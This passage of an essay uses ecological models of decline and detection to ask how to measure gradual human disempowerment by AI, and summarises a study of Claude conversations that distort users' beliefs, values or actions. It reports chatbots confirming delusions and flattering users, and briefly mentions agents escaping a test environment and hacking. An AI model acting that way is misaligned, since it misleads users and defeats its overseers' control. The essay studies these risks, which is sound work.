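Ecologists also look for populations that take longer to recover from setbacks. In a simple model where hunters kill a fixed share of the animals each year, a population recovers about two-thirds of a small loss in 1/(r − h) years, where r is its maximum growth rate and h is the share killed. If r is 4% and hunters kill 1%, this takes about 33 years. If they kill 3%, it takes 100 years. At 3.9%, just below the 4% at which the population can no longer sustain itself, it takes 1,000.

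A population in this state tends to fluctuate more widely, and each year's numbers resemble the previous year's more closely. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, warn that many records are too short or too noisy to show either change. A sudden shock can also cause a collapse with no slowing beforehand, and slowing can precede changes that do no serious harm. Even a correct warning doesn't show when the collapse will come.

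### Extinction debt and shifting baselines

A species can be doomed long before it disappears. In 1994 the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues called the future losses from past habitat destruction an "extinction debt". In long-lived animals, this debt can go unnoticed for decades. Suppose a herd of 1,000 elephants stops raising calves because people have taken its best feeding grounds, and 3% of the adults die each year. After 20 years there are still about 540 elephants, and a visitor might think the herd was safe. Restoring the land could still save it, but only while some of the females are young enough to breed.

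Human skills can disappear in the same way. Suppose a tax office stops training people to do assessments by hand, and its trained staff retire evenly over 30 years. After 15 years, half of them are still there, so the office can cope with a computer failure. It may not discover the loss until the last of them have gone.

People also get used to losses. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. If a stock falls by 1% a year, 70% of the fish are gone after four consecutive 30-year careers, but no scientist has seen the stock fall by more than about a quarter. Svenning and colleagues note that conservationists usually compare today's wildlife with that of AD 1500 or later, when people had already removed many large animals.

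People's baseline for judging AI's effects could shift within a few years. Someone who starts an office job in 2026 may never have seen it done without AI. The remedy is to record now how people do a task without AI, how long it takes and how many mistakes they make, so that later measurements can be compared with a fixed baseline.

### How long would it take to notice?

Even a careful observer needs time to distinguish a slow decline from random error. Suppose a population falls by 1% a year, and each annual survey has a random error of 20%. An observer who fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts will find a slope about two standard errors from zero, a common standard for taking a trend seriously, after roughly

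n = [12 × (2s/b)²]^(1/3)

surveys, where s is the survey error and b is the yearly decline. With s at 0.2 and b at 0.01, n is about 27. By then nearly a quarter of the animals are gone.

After 27 years, the observer would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting the decline, because survey errors could make it look smaller than it is. An 80% chance on the same test would take about 34 years, by which time 29% of the animals would be gone.

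| Yearly decline | Survey error | Years to reach two standard errors | Animals lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 27 | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 17 | 16% |
| 2% | 20% | 17 | 29% |
| 5% | 20% | 9 | 37% |

People notice a faster decline sooner, but they have lost more by the time they notice it. More frequent surveys help. If the observer in the last row counted every month instead of every year, with an independent error each time, the trend would reach two standard errors in about four years, after a loss of 18%. But counting more often wouldn't correct the mistake if every survey missed the same herds.

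AI is changing quickly enough that annual statistics may arrive too late to be much use. Monthly measurements of a few important things, made the same way each time, would help more.

### What should people measure for AI?

Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how disempowered people are. The usual economic figures won't show this. Suppose people direct all of an economy's spending at first, and the amount they direct then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 20 years, people direct 80% more spending, but only 27% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that prosperity could hide it.

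A direct test is to see whether people can still run an essential service without AI. Under safe conditions, a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day and record how many patients the staff treated and how long the service took to return to normal. If recovery took longer each year, staff would probably be losing skills. Leading AI companies already depend heavily on AI for programming. If Anthropic's staff are right that it makes them about 12 times as fast, they would finish about a twelfth as much in a day without it. But this is their own estimate, and software companies adopt AI unusually early, so it doesn't show how a hospital would cope.

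People also need to be able to reverse AI's decisions. We could count how often people appeal refused loans or benefit claims and how often reviewers overturn the refusals, but low numbers might mean either that the decisions are good or that nobody checks them properly. A better test is to plant 100 known errors among the decisions and count how many the reviewers catch and correct. The best recent evidence on reversibility is only an anecdote. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped from a test environment, so a leading company could still stop its own work. The pause couldn't undo the hacking the agents had already done, and it doesn't show that a whole industry could stop.

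Control of spending and information is harder to measure. Official figures for consumer spending don't show whether the buyer compared ten products or accepted an AI's first suggestion. A survey could measure the share of spending, by value, that people chose or checked themselves. For information, a useful measure would be the share of evidence about AI that outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic's redactions from METR's 2026 assessment make it harder for other people to notice a problem, although some secrecy may be justified. The redactions are also an example of control by a company rather than by AI.

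Finally, institutions may care less about people if they no longer need human labor. The obvious measure is the share of national income that goes to workers, which was still about 60% in the United States when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025. But this share could give a late warning, because in some models wages rise before they collapse, and it could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as monopolies or weaker unions. Governments could also track how much of their tax revenue comes from wages.

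Combining these measures into a single index of human influence would be convenient but risky. If people scored 90 out of 100 for control of each of food, health care and transport, but 10 for control of the armed forces, the average would still be 70. The lowest score would matter more than the average, because whoever controlled the armed forces might be able to take over everything else.

### Who's in charge of the conversation?

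The largest direct study so far looks at individuals instead of institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues say that people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about wildlife. Or the person might submit a public comment they asked the AI to write, even though it doesn't express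 what they think.

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of reality distortion, a chatbot might confirm someone's delusion about a government plot. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote.

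| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
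| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

These rates are low, but chatbots have a huge number of users. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. In some of the worst cases, chatbots treated ordinary coincidences as proof of stalking. In others, users asked for a script for every message to a romantic partner. Some users later wrote "it wasn't me" about such messages. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

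User satisfaction would have been a misleading sign. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations highly when they had apparently adopted a false belief, and gave low ratings mainly when they regretted what they had done. A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make the problem worse while receiving few complaints.

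The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, but this evidence is weaker. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But it may reflect a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

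The ratings are rough. On a four-level scale, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell what most users did next, and they may have missed many cases of real harm. They also had no comparison group. Friends, horoscopes and internet forums also confirm people's mistaken beliefs, and without knowing how often they do, we can't tell how much Claude added.

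The study provides little evidence about who controls companies or governments. Someone can follow a chatbot's bad advice about a partner and still vote, work and change their mind. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link that their data can't test, in which people who rely on AI outcompete those who don't, even if the AI users' work no longer reflects their values.

### Ordinary adoption or loss of control?

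Most of the growth in AI use may well be harmless. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, but that count includes people who could easily stop. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where the study found little potential for disempowerment. Losing a skill doesn't always matter either. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want with satellite navigation.

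Adoption of AI becomes a loss of control when people can't refuse the system, correct it or replace it, and what it does no longer matches what they want. Dependence alone doesn't show this. Cities can't function without electricity, yet few people would say that electricity has disempowered them, because people decide what to use it for. AI is different when it also makes the decisions, but even then, people may reasonably follow its advice, as they follow a good doctor's, if they can check its record and go elsewhere.

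Some findings would count strongly against alarm. For example, AI use in hospitals might double while staff in drills without it still treated as many patients as before and recovered from losing it just as quickly. Reviewers might also keep catching planted errors, and repeated random samples of conversations might show no rise in distorted beliefs. People should agree on these tests and their pass marks beforehand, or they may lower the standard as they get used to AI. The hospital drills should also include staff who trained after AI arrived, because older staff could pass using skills that nobody is learning any more.
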